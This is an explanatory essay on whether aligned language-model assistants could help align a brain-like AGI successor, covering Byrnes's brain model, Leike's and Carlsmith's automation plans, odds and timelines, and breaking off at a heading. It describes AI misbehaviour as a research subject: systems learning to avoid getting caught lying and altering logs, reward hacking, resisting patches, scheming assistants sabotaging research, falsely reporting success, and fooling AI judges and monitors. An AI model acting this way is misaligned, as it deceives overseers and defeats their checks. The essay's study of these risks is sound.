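# Aligned language-model assistants as a bridge to aligning brain-like AI

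## What is a brain-like successor, and why would it need different alignment work?

A language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI system that developers first train to predict large amounts of human text and other data, and then train to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Most alignment research now concerns language models, but some researchers expect these to be replaced by a different kind of AI that learns and plans more as a brain does. The methods that keep language models well behaved may fail on such a successor. People who make the bridge argument think today's research would still be useful, because trustworthy assistants could do much of the research needed to align the successor.

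Judging that claim requires some idea of how both kinds of system work. The fullest description of the second kind, brain-like AGI, comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety as a research fellow at Astera. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the whole range of human intellectual abilities.)

### How developers make a language-model assistant

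Developers start by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict text. They run an enormous body of mostly human text through the network, which predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more likely next time. To write, the finished network predicts the next token and outputs its prediction.

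A large language model (LLM) turns observations directly into behaviour, with no desire in between. Byrnes calls this imitative learning, and in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he says it is much stranger than people now notice. A person who hears a sentence does not automatically say it. Hearing and speaking use different machinery, and she copies the speaker only if she wants to.

At this stage, the network can continue a legal brief or a flame war equally well. Developers then train it to predict text in sample conversations where an assistant follows instructions. Next, they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts, the attempts are scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more common. The scores may come from people who compare two answers, from another language model given a list of criteria, or from an automatic checker that tests whether code runs or an answer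 matches the key. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* uses a comparison that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made in 2016, in which prediction is the cake, instruction training is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The lecture adds that, now that models work as agents, reinforcement learning may use too much computing power for "cherry" to fit.

Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that nearly all of the finished assistant comes from imitative learning. He illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which a network with random weights has one chance in 10^100 of completing some task, imitation raises that to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, imitation supplied about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. He grants that those last 10 bits separate a useless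 tool from a useful one, but in his view they mostly select among things the model could already do.

He explains the assistants' decent behaviour in the same way. People seldom write something kind or honest as a first step towards betrayal, so a model that reproduces human patterns tends to stay kind too. Others give a similar explanation, the persona selection model, in which the base network simulates many possible writers and later training biases it towards one character. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes this model from a sceptic's point of view.

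The experimental support is mixed. Byrnes cites a 2025 experiment by Yue and colleagues in which a model without the final reinforcement learning could generally solve the same problems as the fully trained version, given up to a thousand or so tries. Liu and colleagues, also in 2025, reported problems that only the fully trained model solved. Byrnes doubts that either result settles much about the best current models, since the experiments used older, open ones. A reader of his post objected that most bits record trivia, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, while goals and habits of reasoning may take up very few bits and matter far more. Byrnes agreed with most of this but maintained that imitation shapes goals too.

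Imitation doesn't guarantee good conduct either. In *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes matches each stage of training with a typical fault. Imitating human text passes on human vices. Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which by his account had no reinforcement learning, picked fights and urged a journalist to leave his wife. Training on people's approval leads to flattery. Training with automatic checkers rewards anything that passes the check, including cheating, and training with AI judges teaches a model to fool them. The more developers use a stage, the more of its fault they should expect. Byrnes therefore thinks the growth of reinforcement learning is steadily diluting whatever niceness came from imitation, though nobody knows how fast.

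### How brain-like AGI would work

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a machine that gets its abilities from the same kinds of learning and planning algorithms as the brain. It doesn't have to simulate individual neurons, copy anyone's brain, or have human drives. Nobody has built one. He thinks MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games and video games, is a better guide to the safety of brain-like AGI than any existing language model.

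*Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the third chapter of his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex. It learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and gradually become useful with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It runs reflexes and sends rewards to the learning subsystem. On this account, human and squirrel cortexes run broadly similar learning algorithms, but humans and squirrels learn to do very different things because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's brainstem rewards social standing.

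Evolution fixed the steering circuits long before mortgages or professional rivals existed, so we need to explain how such things can feel good or bad. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires, although his brainstem has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that the brain has a large set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes the activity of the learning subsystem as input and learns to predict one particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as a reward, a shiver or tears. These predictors would connect learned ideas to innate reactions.

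Decisions come out of a loop between the parts, which *Big picture of motivation*, the sixth chapter, goes through step by step:

1. The cortex produces a thought, say "I'm going to eat that candy", within the limits of what it has learned about how the world works.
2. The Thought Assessors score the thought. One of them forecasts a sweet taste within seconds.
3. The steering subsystem combines the scores with its own information, such as hunger or pain, and returns an overall verdict of good or bad.
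4. A good thought stays and starts to move the muscles. A bad one vanishes, and the cortex tries another.
5. What happens next corrects the predictors, so that the following round goes a little differently.

Engineers would call this model-based reinforcement learning. The model is a learned picture of the world that the system uses to predict consequences before acting, and reinforcement is the way good and bad outcomes change what it pursues. A child who touches a hot stove will later think of touching it, foresee the burn and leave it alone. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, and so keep changing its own weights, for as long as it ran.

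Many people dispute the neuroscience. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes lists Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists among those who would deny that the cortex learns from scratch. The *Asterisk* essay, which is friendly to him, cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, about what one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. The essay also concedes that the theory's details are far from validated. Byrnes's worry about safety could hold even if much of the neuroscience is wrong. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), he extends it to any AGI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or search, whether or not the brain works as he thinks.

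### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness by default

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes begins by asking how a competent AI finds the right actions. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.) An AI that builds a company over several years cannot be acting at random, and Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who know what to do, or it has preferences about how the future turns out and searches for actions that bring that future about. An AI that imitates mostly decent people picks up some of their decency, while one that searches for actions will be decent only if decency is part of its objective.

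Practitioners have watched this happen for decades on a small scale. One student used an evolutionary algorithm to breed a program that played a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The winning program requested moves extremely far away, which crashed its opponent, so it won by default. This flaw was easy to patch. But a system able to carry out clever plans in the real world would find that staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any objective, and it could foresee the patch and prevent it.

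People are an obvious counterexample, because on Byrnes's account human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, yet most people are not sociopaths. He replies that evolution put social instincts into the steering subsystem. Intelligence does not require these instincts, he argues, since high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them and still understand the world perfectly well. Developers of a brain-like AGI would have to include something like curiosity for the system to learn, but they could leave out compassion, and nobody currently knows how to program it. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists.

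Critics point out that reinforcement learning never produces a perfect maximiser of its reward. He agrees but thinks this helps very little, since an AI with inconsistent goals can still lack any concern for people. He is also not reassured by the argument that laws and markets make cooperation worthwhile for AI systems. He says this will hold only until those systems can run the world without us.

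### Learning not to lie, in both designs

Suppose a user asks an AI to repair a program, and then asks whether it has tested the repair. It has not.

A language model's training text contains many examples of people in this situation, some admitting the truth and others covering it up, and the base network could continue with either. Instruction training adds conversations in which the assistant admits the truth, which makes admission the usual continuation. Human raters strengthen this habit when they can spot a bluff, but weaken it when a confident falsehood pleases them. An automatic checker that tests only whether the program runs does not score honesty. If the assistant answers "no, I haven't run the tests", it does so mainly because a conscientious person would write something like that here.

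A brain-like system could learn a great deal about honesty from the same text, including who admits mistakes and which lies people believe. In Byrnes's view, this information alone gives the system no motive to be honest. The motive has to come from the reward function, the rule that scores what the system does. Suppose the programmer adds points when the user approves of the work and subtracts many when a check of the logs exposes a false claim. Early on, the system claims to have run tests, the logs contradict it, and it loses points. Its learned predictors then give similar thoughts lower scores. But the system has lost points only for detected lies, while false claims that no log could contradict have pleased the user. The predictors therefore come to track the risk of exposure. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes this as "it's bad to lie" turning into "it's bad to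 get caught lying". A planner searching for high-scoring plans may then come up with altering the log.

Stricter checks would catch more lies but wouldn't resolve that ambiguity. Both systems could still give the same truthful answer in a test, but for different reasons that would lead them to behave differently once checking stops.

### Why the alignment problem changes

Developers can tell a language model much of what they want in ordinary language and count on it to interpret them fairly sensibly. By contrast, a brain-like AGI's reward function would be computer code, and its learning algorithm would respond to that code regardless of what the programmer meant. Understanding the programmer's intention would not by itself make the system adopt it.

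Developers already use trained judges as reward functions for language models, but Byrnes argues that a judge would have a much harder job with a brain-like AGI. In a language model, the judge slightly shifts the choice among behaviours that imitation has already supplied, and developers often add a penalty that stops the model from drifting far from its original state. A brain-like AGI starts with no behaviour worth keeping, so the reward has to build all of it, which takes much stronger optimisation. Trained judges become unreliable under that much optimisation. For example, a search for the image that a picture classifier scores highest produces weird patterns or something close to static. Byrnes expects that a resourceful person with years to practise getting high marks from an AI judge would become an expert at tricking it.

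Even a well-written reward function would not be enough, because the system acts on its learned predictions of reward. If part of the function has never been triggered, the system has no reason to value it, and a sufficiently capable system might delete that part before it ever takes effect. Byrnes thinks many designs would share this weakness, which AI researchers usually call goal misgeneralisation.

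A brain-like AGI would also be harder to test than a language model. Developers can expect a language model to keep the weights they tested after its release, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning, and its new knowledge would give it options that nobody had considered during testing. Good intentions during a test would not guarantee good intentions six months later. Developers could repeatedly pause the system to test it again, but Byrnes expects a less careful competitor to let its own system run at full speed. His research focuses mainly on what to put in the reward function.

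### What might come after today's models

The need for this different alignment work depends on what kind of AI comes next, and researchers disagree about that. Most people in AI safety expect language models themselves to develop into superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on alignment, safety and AI governance think this way, including many who grant in principle that the algorithms might change. If they are right, according to the *Asterisk* essay, there is little to learn about AI safety from his model of the brain.

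Seth Herd spent 23 years in a laboratory that built computer models of brain function. He estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI capable of taking control from people will be a language model with added human-like faculties, chiefly lasting memory, better planning and the ability to notice its own errors. Developers would probably align it much as they align language models now, but he warns that the same methods may give different results in a system that remembers and keeps learning.

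The boundary between language models and brain-like AI could also blur if reinforcement learning gave language models so much of their ability that imitation no longer explained what they do. Byrnes accepts that this could lead to superintelligence and thinks ruthlessness would return with it. One of his readers objected that such a hybrid might keep human-like goals from having first learned by imitation.

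Byrnes expects AGI to come from a paradigm other than language models. He thinks language models will never be able to work things out far beyond what people have already written down. He also thinks someone will eventually find the kind of algorithm that lets human societies do so, and that superintelligence will follow soon after. LeCun also expects AGI to come from something other than language models, and his proposed design overlaps substantially with Byrnes's picture of the brain.

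## How could aligning language models help if they are displaced?

The bridge argument can hold even if today's alignment methods fail on a brain-like successor, but only if several other things go right.

### The bridge argument step by step

At full strength, the argument runs like this:

1. A different kind of AI, such as brain-like AGI, may displace language models before anyone knows how to align it.
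2. Language-model assistants will be able to do expert-level research before the successor exists, or at least while it is still weak enough for people to correct.
3. Their ability will extend to the successor's alignment problem, although they learned from research on other systems.
4. If people align the assistants well, the assistants will do this research honestly and carefully, and people will catch enough of the remaining mistakes to rely on the results.
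5. Developers will give the assistants enough time and computing power for the work, and will act on what they find.
6. Therefore, aligning language models now makes a safe successor more likely, even if none of today's methods works on the successor itself.

Today's alignment research is relevant to premise 4. Companies will make assistants more capable whatever safety researchers do, because customers pay for capable assistants. But customers are less able to reward an assistant for doing its honest best on a question whose answer nobody can check.

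Aligned assistants would be useful even if they didn't solve the whole problem, as long as they helped people get further than they would alone. Research on aligning language models is also directly useful if they aren't displaced, so a researcher can do it without knowing which kind of AI will prevail. It still may not be the best use of a researcher's time. Someone who is confident that brain-like AGI is coming might do more good by working on its reward function today.

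### From a 2022 essay to a company plan

People proposed automating alignment research well before they applied the idea to displaced language models. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, set out an early version in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). A minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike wanted an AI system aligned just enough to speed up alignment research. People could then use it to align more capable systems. He reasoned that humanity can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and that a permanent solution to alignment may not be among them.

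Such a system could be useful despite serious limitations. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things at once. Researchers could generate a hundred or even a million ideas with it and keep the best. It wouldn't need access to the open internet, and it could even withhold some relevant information, as long as it sometimes produced something useful. Leike thought the field had more promising projects than people to carry them out. Automation would let organisations turn money and computing power into alignment research.

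Picking the best of a million ideas works only if people can recognise a good one. Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, though several readers of his essay disputed this. He also acknowledged that alignment experiments look much like other machine-learning experiments, so a system that could do them could probably speed up AI development too. He expected AI development to be automated anyway. One commenter thought there was a roughly even chance that AI would start to outdo people at improving AI before it made progress on alignment. Another thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems mattered about as much as doing the research by hand.

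OpenAI adopted this idea in July 2023. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

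The announcement also explained how the team would align the automated researcher. AI systems would help people judge answers that were too hard to judge unaided, and the team would study how training on those answers carried over to tasks that nobody could supervise. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview from the same month, explains that once people had a trustworthy AI researcher, they would use it to solve the rest of the problem.

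OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, after both leaders resigned. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that, according to unnamed sources, the company never delivered the promised computing power. According to Quartz's summary of the reporting, OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One source said the company never made clear whether it meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. If those sources are right, premise 5 did not hold in the one case where a leading company had publicly committed to a number.

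The approach continued after the team ended. According to *Almost nobody is working on alignment* (Nguyen and Barnett, 2026), by June 2026 many people were aligning current or next-generation models so that these could help align later ones, in the hope that this would scale to superintelligence. Nguyen and Barnett don't call this a mistake, but they want readers to notice how few people work directly on the ambitious version of the problem.

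### Carlsmith's alignment MVP

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended the approach at length in two essays from 2025. In one of them, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" in a stricter sense, to mean AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

Carlsmith compares two ways of reaching an aligned superintelligence. People could work everything out themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP and continue with its help. An MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people can build the superintelligence unaided, they can also build an MVP. But they might be able to build an MVP and never reach aligned superintelligence without help. Even if both routes would work, he expects the one through an MVP to be faster. He notes that people already assume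 this about capabilities, since hardly anyone imagines humans building superintelligence without help from earlier AI.

This reasoning becomes weaker if language models are only a bridge. An aligned brain-like superintelligence could do alignment research, but it would arrive too late to help with its own creation. The MVP would have to be a language model, and Byrnes doubts that language models can go far beyond what people have written down. If he is right, people might find a way to align brain-like AGI without ever having a language model that is an expert at alignment research.

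A similar problem affects Carlsmith's reason for thinking that AIs capable of doing alignment research will exist in time. He expects any AI that could take control from people to also be capable of top-level alignment research, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. So for some period before a disaster, somebody would probably have a system that could do the work. But if language models have been displaced, that system could be the AI that replaced them, which nobody yet knows how to trust.

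An MVP would not require a handoff, the point at which people stop checking the substance of the research. Carlsmith suggests that people could let an automated process run, read its work as it came out, and step in only when something looked wrong. He also lists ways to fail even with AI that is good enough. The AI might scheme, covertly pursuing its own goal while appearing to cooperate. There might be too few examples of good alignment research to train it on, since the field is young. Or people might give the MVP too little time and computing power. He still thinks there is "a real shot" at success.

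### Two feedback loops

The companion essay, *AI for AI safety*, explains why Carlsmith thinks the matter is urgent. He describes two loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which are even better at this. In the safety loop, people use AI that is currently safe to get better at handling the next, more capable AI, which they can then safely use for the same purpose. Things go well if the safety loop stays ahead of the capability loop or slows it down. Carlsmith expects disaster if AI does the capabilities research while safety research depends on a small number of humans, unless the problem is easy or people hold back AI development.

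The safety loop covers more than research on how to shape an AI's goals. Assistants could find and repair security holes that a rogue AI would use, watch for rogue activity, or help governments verify an agreement to slow down AI development. In a footnote, Carlsmith also counts as alignment research the search for safer routes to advanced AI, including new paradigms whose security is easier to verify. On that view, assistants might help people choose what kind of AI comes next as well as align it.

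This depends on what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but, given people's precautions, cannot overpower humanity. He admits that this period may not exist or may pass too quickly to be useful. Slowing down during it would be more useful than slowing down earlier, because AIs could work on safety in the extra time. He also concedes that people are right to be suspicious of a plan to develop AI quickly until it is almost too dangerous and only then slow down.

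If Byrnes is right about the limits of language models, they could stay for years in the sweet spot where AI is useful but unable to take over. Their successor, a different kind of AI, might pass through it in months. We could then infer little from the assistants' safety about how much time people have to use them.

Some critics reject the whole approach. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that people need to solve alignment before they can safely use AI to solve it. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone by default, went further in early 2024. They thought humanity should not attempt the technical problem at its current level of intelligence and should first find ways to make people smarter.

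Byrnes's account of language models suggests an answer to Leahy, though Byrnes didn't intend it as one. If language models behave fairly decently because they imitate people, then developers can have helpful AI before they solve alignment for systems that don't imitate people. One of Byrnes's readers argued in a forum comment that if advanced language models help invent dangerous reinforcement learners, people will also have powerful and relatively harmless language models to help with safety work. The reader found it strange that so few people had explored this. Byrnes replied that plenty of capable humans could already do such work, but hardly any of them choose to.

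### Direct and indirect transfer

Leike's plan is for people to align one model at a time. He argued in 2023 that they only need to know how to align the next generation, "GPT-N+1", which is a much easier problem than aligning a superintelligence. This is reassuring as long as each generation resembles the last, but after a change of paradigm the next generation would be very different. Work on language models could help people make that transition in two ways.

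Direct transfer means using the methods or findings on the successor. Indirect transfer means using the aligned language models as researchers or overseers. The case for both usually assumes that the successor is at least as powerful as today's language models but not wildly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do specific things. Going from there to superintelligence would be another large step.

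Many safety tests might transfer directly to brain-like AI because they measure only behavior. Researchers give an AI a task, such as one where it could profit from a lie, and record what it does. They could run the same tests on almost any AI, with the same software.

Tools for looking inside a system may also carry over, though this is less certain. Many of them break a network's activity into components, only a few of which are active at once. A general AI of any design should need only a fraction of its knowledge for a given task, so researchers may be able to break down its activity in a similar way. If different AI systems represent the world internally in similar ways, researchers might also be able to use a language model to translate the successor's activity into English.

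Researchers could also repeat whole experiments on brain-like AI. In one type, they train a model to have a hidden objective and see whether a separate team can discover it. In another, they put a model in situations where it can get a high score by cheating, let it learn to cheat, and check whether its behaviour elsewhere gets worse. Both types need a system that people can train, but it doesn't have to be a language model. Even if the results differ, researchers will have learned which questions to ask.

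Other work would be lost. Developers now monitor many models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. They couldn't do this with a successor that doesn't reason in words. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) adds that current tools for looking inside networks may not suit a new architecture, and that a system that doesn't use deep learning might put researchers "back at square one".

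It would be more awkward if a test ran perfectly but its results were meaningless. Suppose a questionnaire reliably identifies language models that flatter their users. A brain-like AGI could fill in the same questionnaire, but its answers might be unrelated to whether it flatters anyone. It might also be better than a language model at recognising a test. And since it would keep learning, even an accurate result could soon be out of date. I don't expect direct transfer to be the main way that aligning language models helps with brain-like AGI, although it could provide early warnings with little effort.

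Indirect transfer avoids most of these difficulties, because the assistants can develop new methods when the old ones fail. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* gives this as its first reason for optimism, after a long list of doubts. But indirect transfer makes the assistants' own alignment very important, because a scheming assistant could sabotage the research or steer the successor towards the assistant's goals instead of ours.

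Besides not scheming, the assistants have to try their best on questions where nobody can easily check the answer, and they must not announce success too early. Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a reward function that will make a brain-like AGI honest. The assistant writes one, tries it on twenty simple cases, and reports that it works, because confident reports of success pleased the people who rated its answers in training. The assistant has no secret plan, but the developer still ends up with an AGI that has learned only to avoid getting caught.

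Better assistants could also do harm, because people who want to build the successor quickly will use them too, and an assistant that reliably does what its user intends is more useful for that work. Alignment research on language models has always carried this risk, whether or not something else displaces them.

### Help before, during and after development

Assistants could start alignment research before the successor exists. They could study small reinforcement learners, read the neuroscience, propose reward functions and look for ways a clever system would exploit them. Byrnes already does research of this kind, which the assistants could build on. The work would be ready even if the successor arrived suddenly. But nobody could test it on the successor in advance, and some of it would be useless if the successor worked differently than expected.

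Once somebody has built an early, weak version of brain-like AI, the assistants could experiment on it. They could train many copies with slightly different reward functions, compare how the copies behave, and repeat the old language-model studies. The results would settle questions that had been matters of opinion. But this kind of help depends on how much time passes between the AI becoming recognisable as the successor and becoming too capable to correct. If that takes only a few weeks, even very fast assistants may have to wait for training runs to finish.

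Language models could also oversee the successor while it is in use, checking its actions and alerting people to suspicious ones. This oversight can help before anyone knows how to give the successor good goals, so it can gain time for the other work. It becomes less reliable as the successor becomes more capable than the models overseeing it.

### What the odds might look like

The calculation below uses made-up numbers to show how the premises combine. It assumes that the assistants' help makes a difference only if it is in time, competent, sound and used. One column is for the case where people discover the successor, and the other is for the case where the assistants do.

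| The help must be | Meaning | People discover the successor | Assistants discover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In time | Capable assistants exist before the successor is too capable to correct | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Competent | They can do the research this architecture needs | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sound | The results are honest and correct enough to rely on | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Used | Developers assign the work and act on it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
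| All four | Product of the four numbers | 0.09 | 0.22 |

None of the numbers in the first column is especially pessimistic, but their product is only 9%. The first two are higher in the other column because assistants that can invent a new kind of AI must already be excellent researchers and would know something about the architecture they had invented. The assistants could still be too late if the successor improved very quickly. Byrnes expects people to make the discovery, with language models as a helpful tool, which would put us closer to the first column.

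Multiplying the numbers like this is correct only if each one gives the chance of success assuming that the earlier conditions have been met. In symbols, with T, C, S and U for the four conditions:

P(all four) = P(T) × P(C given T) × P(S given T and C) × P(U given T, C and S)

The factors are related, but someone who estimates each one separately and then multiplies is treating them as independent. A long window gives the assistants more time to learn about the successor and people more time to check the assistants' work. A cautious company is likely both to check more and to act on what it finds.

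Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In a calm one the four factors are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, and in a rushed one they are 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The factors average 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, as in the first column. But the help succeeds about 40% of the time in the calm future and less than 1% of the time in the rushed one, so the overall chance is about 21%, more than double the original 9%.

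Raising one factor can also lower another. More competent assistants may lead to the successor sooner, leaving less time, and their mistakes may be harder to spot. A company whose assistants have just discovered a far more profitable kind of AI may be less willing to spare them for safety work, in which case the 0.5 in the last column is too high.

Research on aligning language models mainly affects soundness. If it raised that factor from 0.6 to 0.9 and changed nothing else, the total would rise from 9% to 13.5% in the first column and from about 22% to 32% in the second. The gain would be more than twice as large in the second column, where the assistants are early and competent.

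## Will capable assistants exist before the successor, and for how long?

Assistants can help align the successor only if they become good at alignment research before it becomes too capable to correct. Suppose expert-level assistants arrive at the start of 2028. If a recognisable version of the successor appears a year earlier and becomes too capable to correct six months later, the assistants arrive too late to help. If that takes three years instead, they can help for the last two. If the successor doesn't appear until 2040, they have twelve years to prepare and can then help until it becomes too capable to correct.

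### Three orders of events

The bridge argument is weakest if people find the successor soon, while assistants are still mediocre at alignment research. For example, a small team might publish a learning algorithm that does something no language model can do, and the algorithm might reach superintelligence a year or so later. During that year, the assistants could write code and run experiments, but people would have to supply most of the ideas. Aligning the assistants would still have been useful, mainly because of whatever they had already helped people prepare. Byrnes expects assistants to be about this limited even if the successor is decades away, because he doesn't think language models will ever be more than helpful tools for researchers.

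Alternatively, assistants could discover the successor or do most of the development work. Capable assistants would then, almost by definition, exist before the successor, but they would probably go on improving the new algorithm as fast as they had discovered it, so there could be little time to use them for alignment. They might also be better at inventing learning algorithms than at aligning them, because running an algorithm shows clearly whether it learns, and developers can train assistants on such clear results.

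Byrnes disagrees with this prediction, and says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he isn't sure he would care if it came true. Nearly everyone in alignment already works on the AI that comes before the paradigm shift, and he wants to discuss what comes after it. That is reasonable for his purposes, but who makes the discovery matters a great deal to the bridge argument.

The bridge argument works best if the successor comes much later, after assistants have done good research for years and people have had time to learn what kinds of mistakes they make. That lead may not last, though. Assistants that can do excellent alignment research can probably do excellent AI research too, and somebody will ask them to look for a better kind of AI. A long gap therefore requires either that people refrain from using assistants this way or that the assistants can't find the missing idea.

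### When a successor might come

In June 2025, Byrnes guessed, without much confidence, that the next paradigm would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, so between 2030 and 2050. In defence of the early date, he noted that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though they needed enormous data centres and a new workforce, which he thinks the next paradigm won't need. From his own impression of the research, he doubted that anyone would get there in under five years.

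His view has changed little since then. In early 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he still expected a different paradigm. He admitted that, if forced to guess earlier, he would have underestimated what language models can now do. He had also stopped saying that they would "plateau", since they can keep getting better at many things without ever gaining the abilities he thinks they lack. That concession helps the bridge argument, because the more language models improve before somebody finds the successor, the more they can help when it arrives.

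In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate the date without knowing anything about the algorithm. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If AGI needs something as new as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, the last such change came in 2017, nine years earlier, so the next would be about nine years away. If it needs something as new as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the wait would be about sixteen years.

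He also gives a 25% chance that the change will come within three to five years. A common mathematical form of the rule shows where those figures come from. If T is the time since the last change, the chance that no new one has come after another t years is

P(none within t years) = T / (T + t)

This chance is three quarters when t is a third of T, which is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning. It falls to one half when t equals T, which is nine years for the transformer and sixteen for deep learning. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next transformer, or more than 48 years for the next deep learning.

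Alexander treats the estimate as an upper bound, because the number of AI researchers has grown extremely fast and AI systems will increasingly help them. The method's weakness is that its result depends on the starting point. Counting from the first neural networks of the 1950s gives a wait of about seventy years, while counting from the reasoning models of 2024 gives two. The method also estimates when the next discovery of a given size will come, and that discovery needn't involve brain-like AI. It is still a fair answer to people who assume that anything requiring a new paradigm must be far away.

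Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about this too. One argued that if progress on language models stalls, there is no strong reason to expect a replacement within ten years, since neuroscience is an old field that hasn't yet found the brain's core algorithm. Another replied that computing power has only recently become cheap enough for the necessary experiments. The second reader estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Even so, this reader put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if progress on language models stalls.

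Alexander also argues that the leading companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with more computing power. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try existing proposals, after which progress resumes from where it left off. The successor would then arrive when language models were about as good as they would ever get. This helps the bridge argument if the models have become expert alignment researchers by then, but not if they stalled because they lacked that ability.

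### Who is trying to build one

Several well-known researchers now run companies based on the belief that language models are the wrong route. One is David Silver, who led AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, the largest first funding round in Europe's history. By September it had hired six senior people, including three who had worked with Silver on a program that could beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

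Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, has plans that sound more like Byrnes's brain-like AGI. In July, he and his former student Khurram Javed left the startup Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They want an agent that learns continuously from its own experience and runs on about 20 watts, as a human brain does. In Sequoia Capital's interview with them, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the stated target is a mind with a trillion adjustable parameters that never stops learning. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He also thinks one of the main obstacles, neural networks' tendency to lose old skills as they learn new ones, is "totally curable".

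Yann LeCun left Meta to build world models, systems that learn to predict how a situation will develop and use the predictions to plan. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), his company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion, and papers from his own circle in May showed that current world models "stay brittle". In September, a vice-president of the company said it was in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026).

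Published results in this line of work are improving quickly from a low base. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) presents a system of the type LeCun favours, which predicts a compressed summary of the next situation and ignores most of the visual detail. It succeeded 89.7% of the time at pushing or handling objects, against 28.6% for earlier systems of the same type, and 46.2% of the time on tasks with many steps, up from 10.9%. So in October 2026 a strong example of this approach still failed more than half of the long tasks in its own tests, and those were tasks of physical control, which is very different from research.

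The term "world model" is used loosely, and some world models are closely related to language models. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), which generates and reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, is a transformer whose performance improves as its makers spend more on training. If something like Atlas displaced today's assistants, much of what people know about aligning transformers might still apply.

These companies are heavily funded, but none of their systems competes with a language model at intellectual work. Byrnes would not take this as evidence that the successor is far off, because he expects it to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent.

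### Why Byrnes expects a short window

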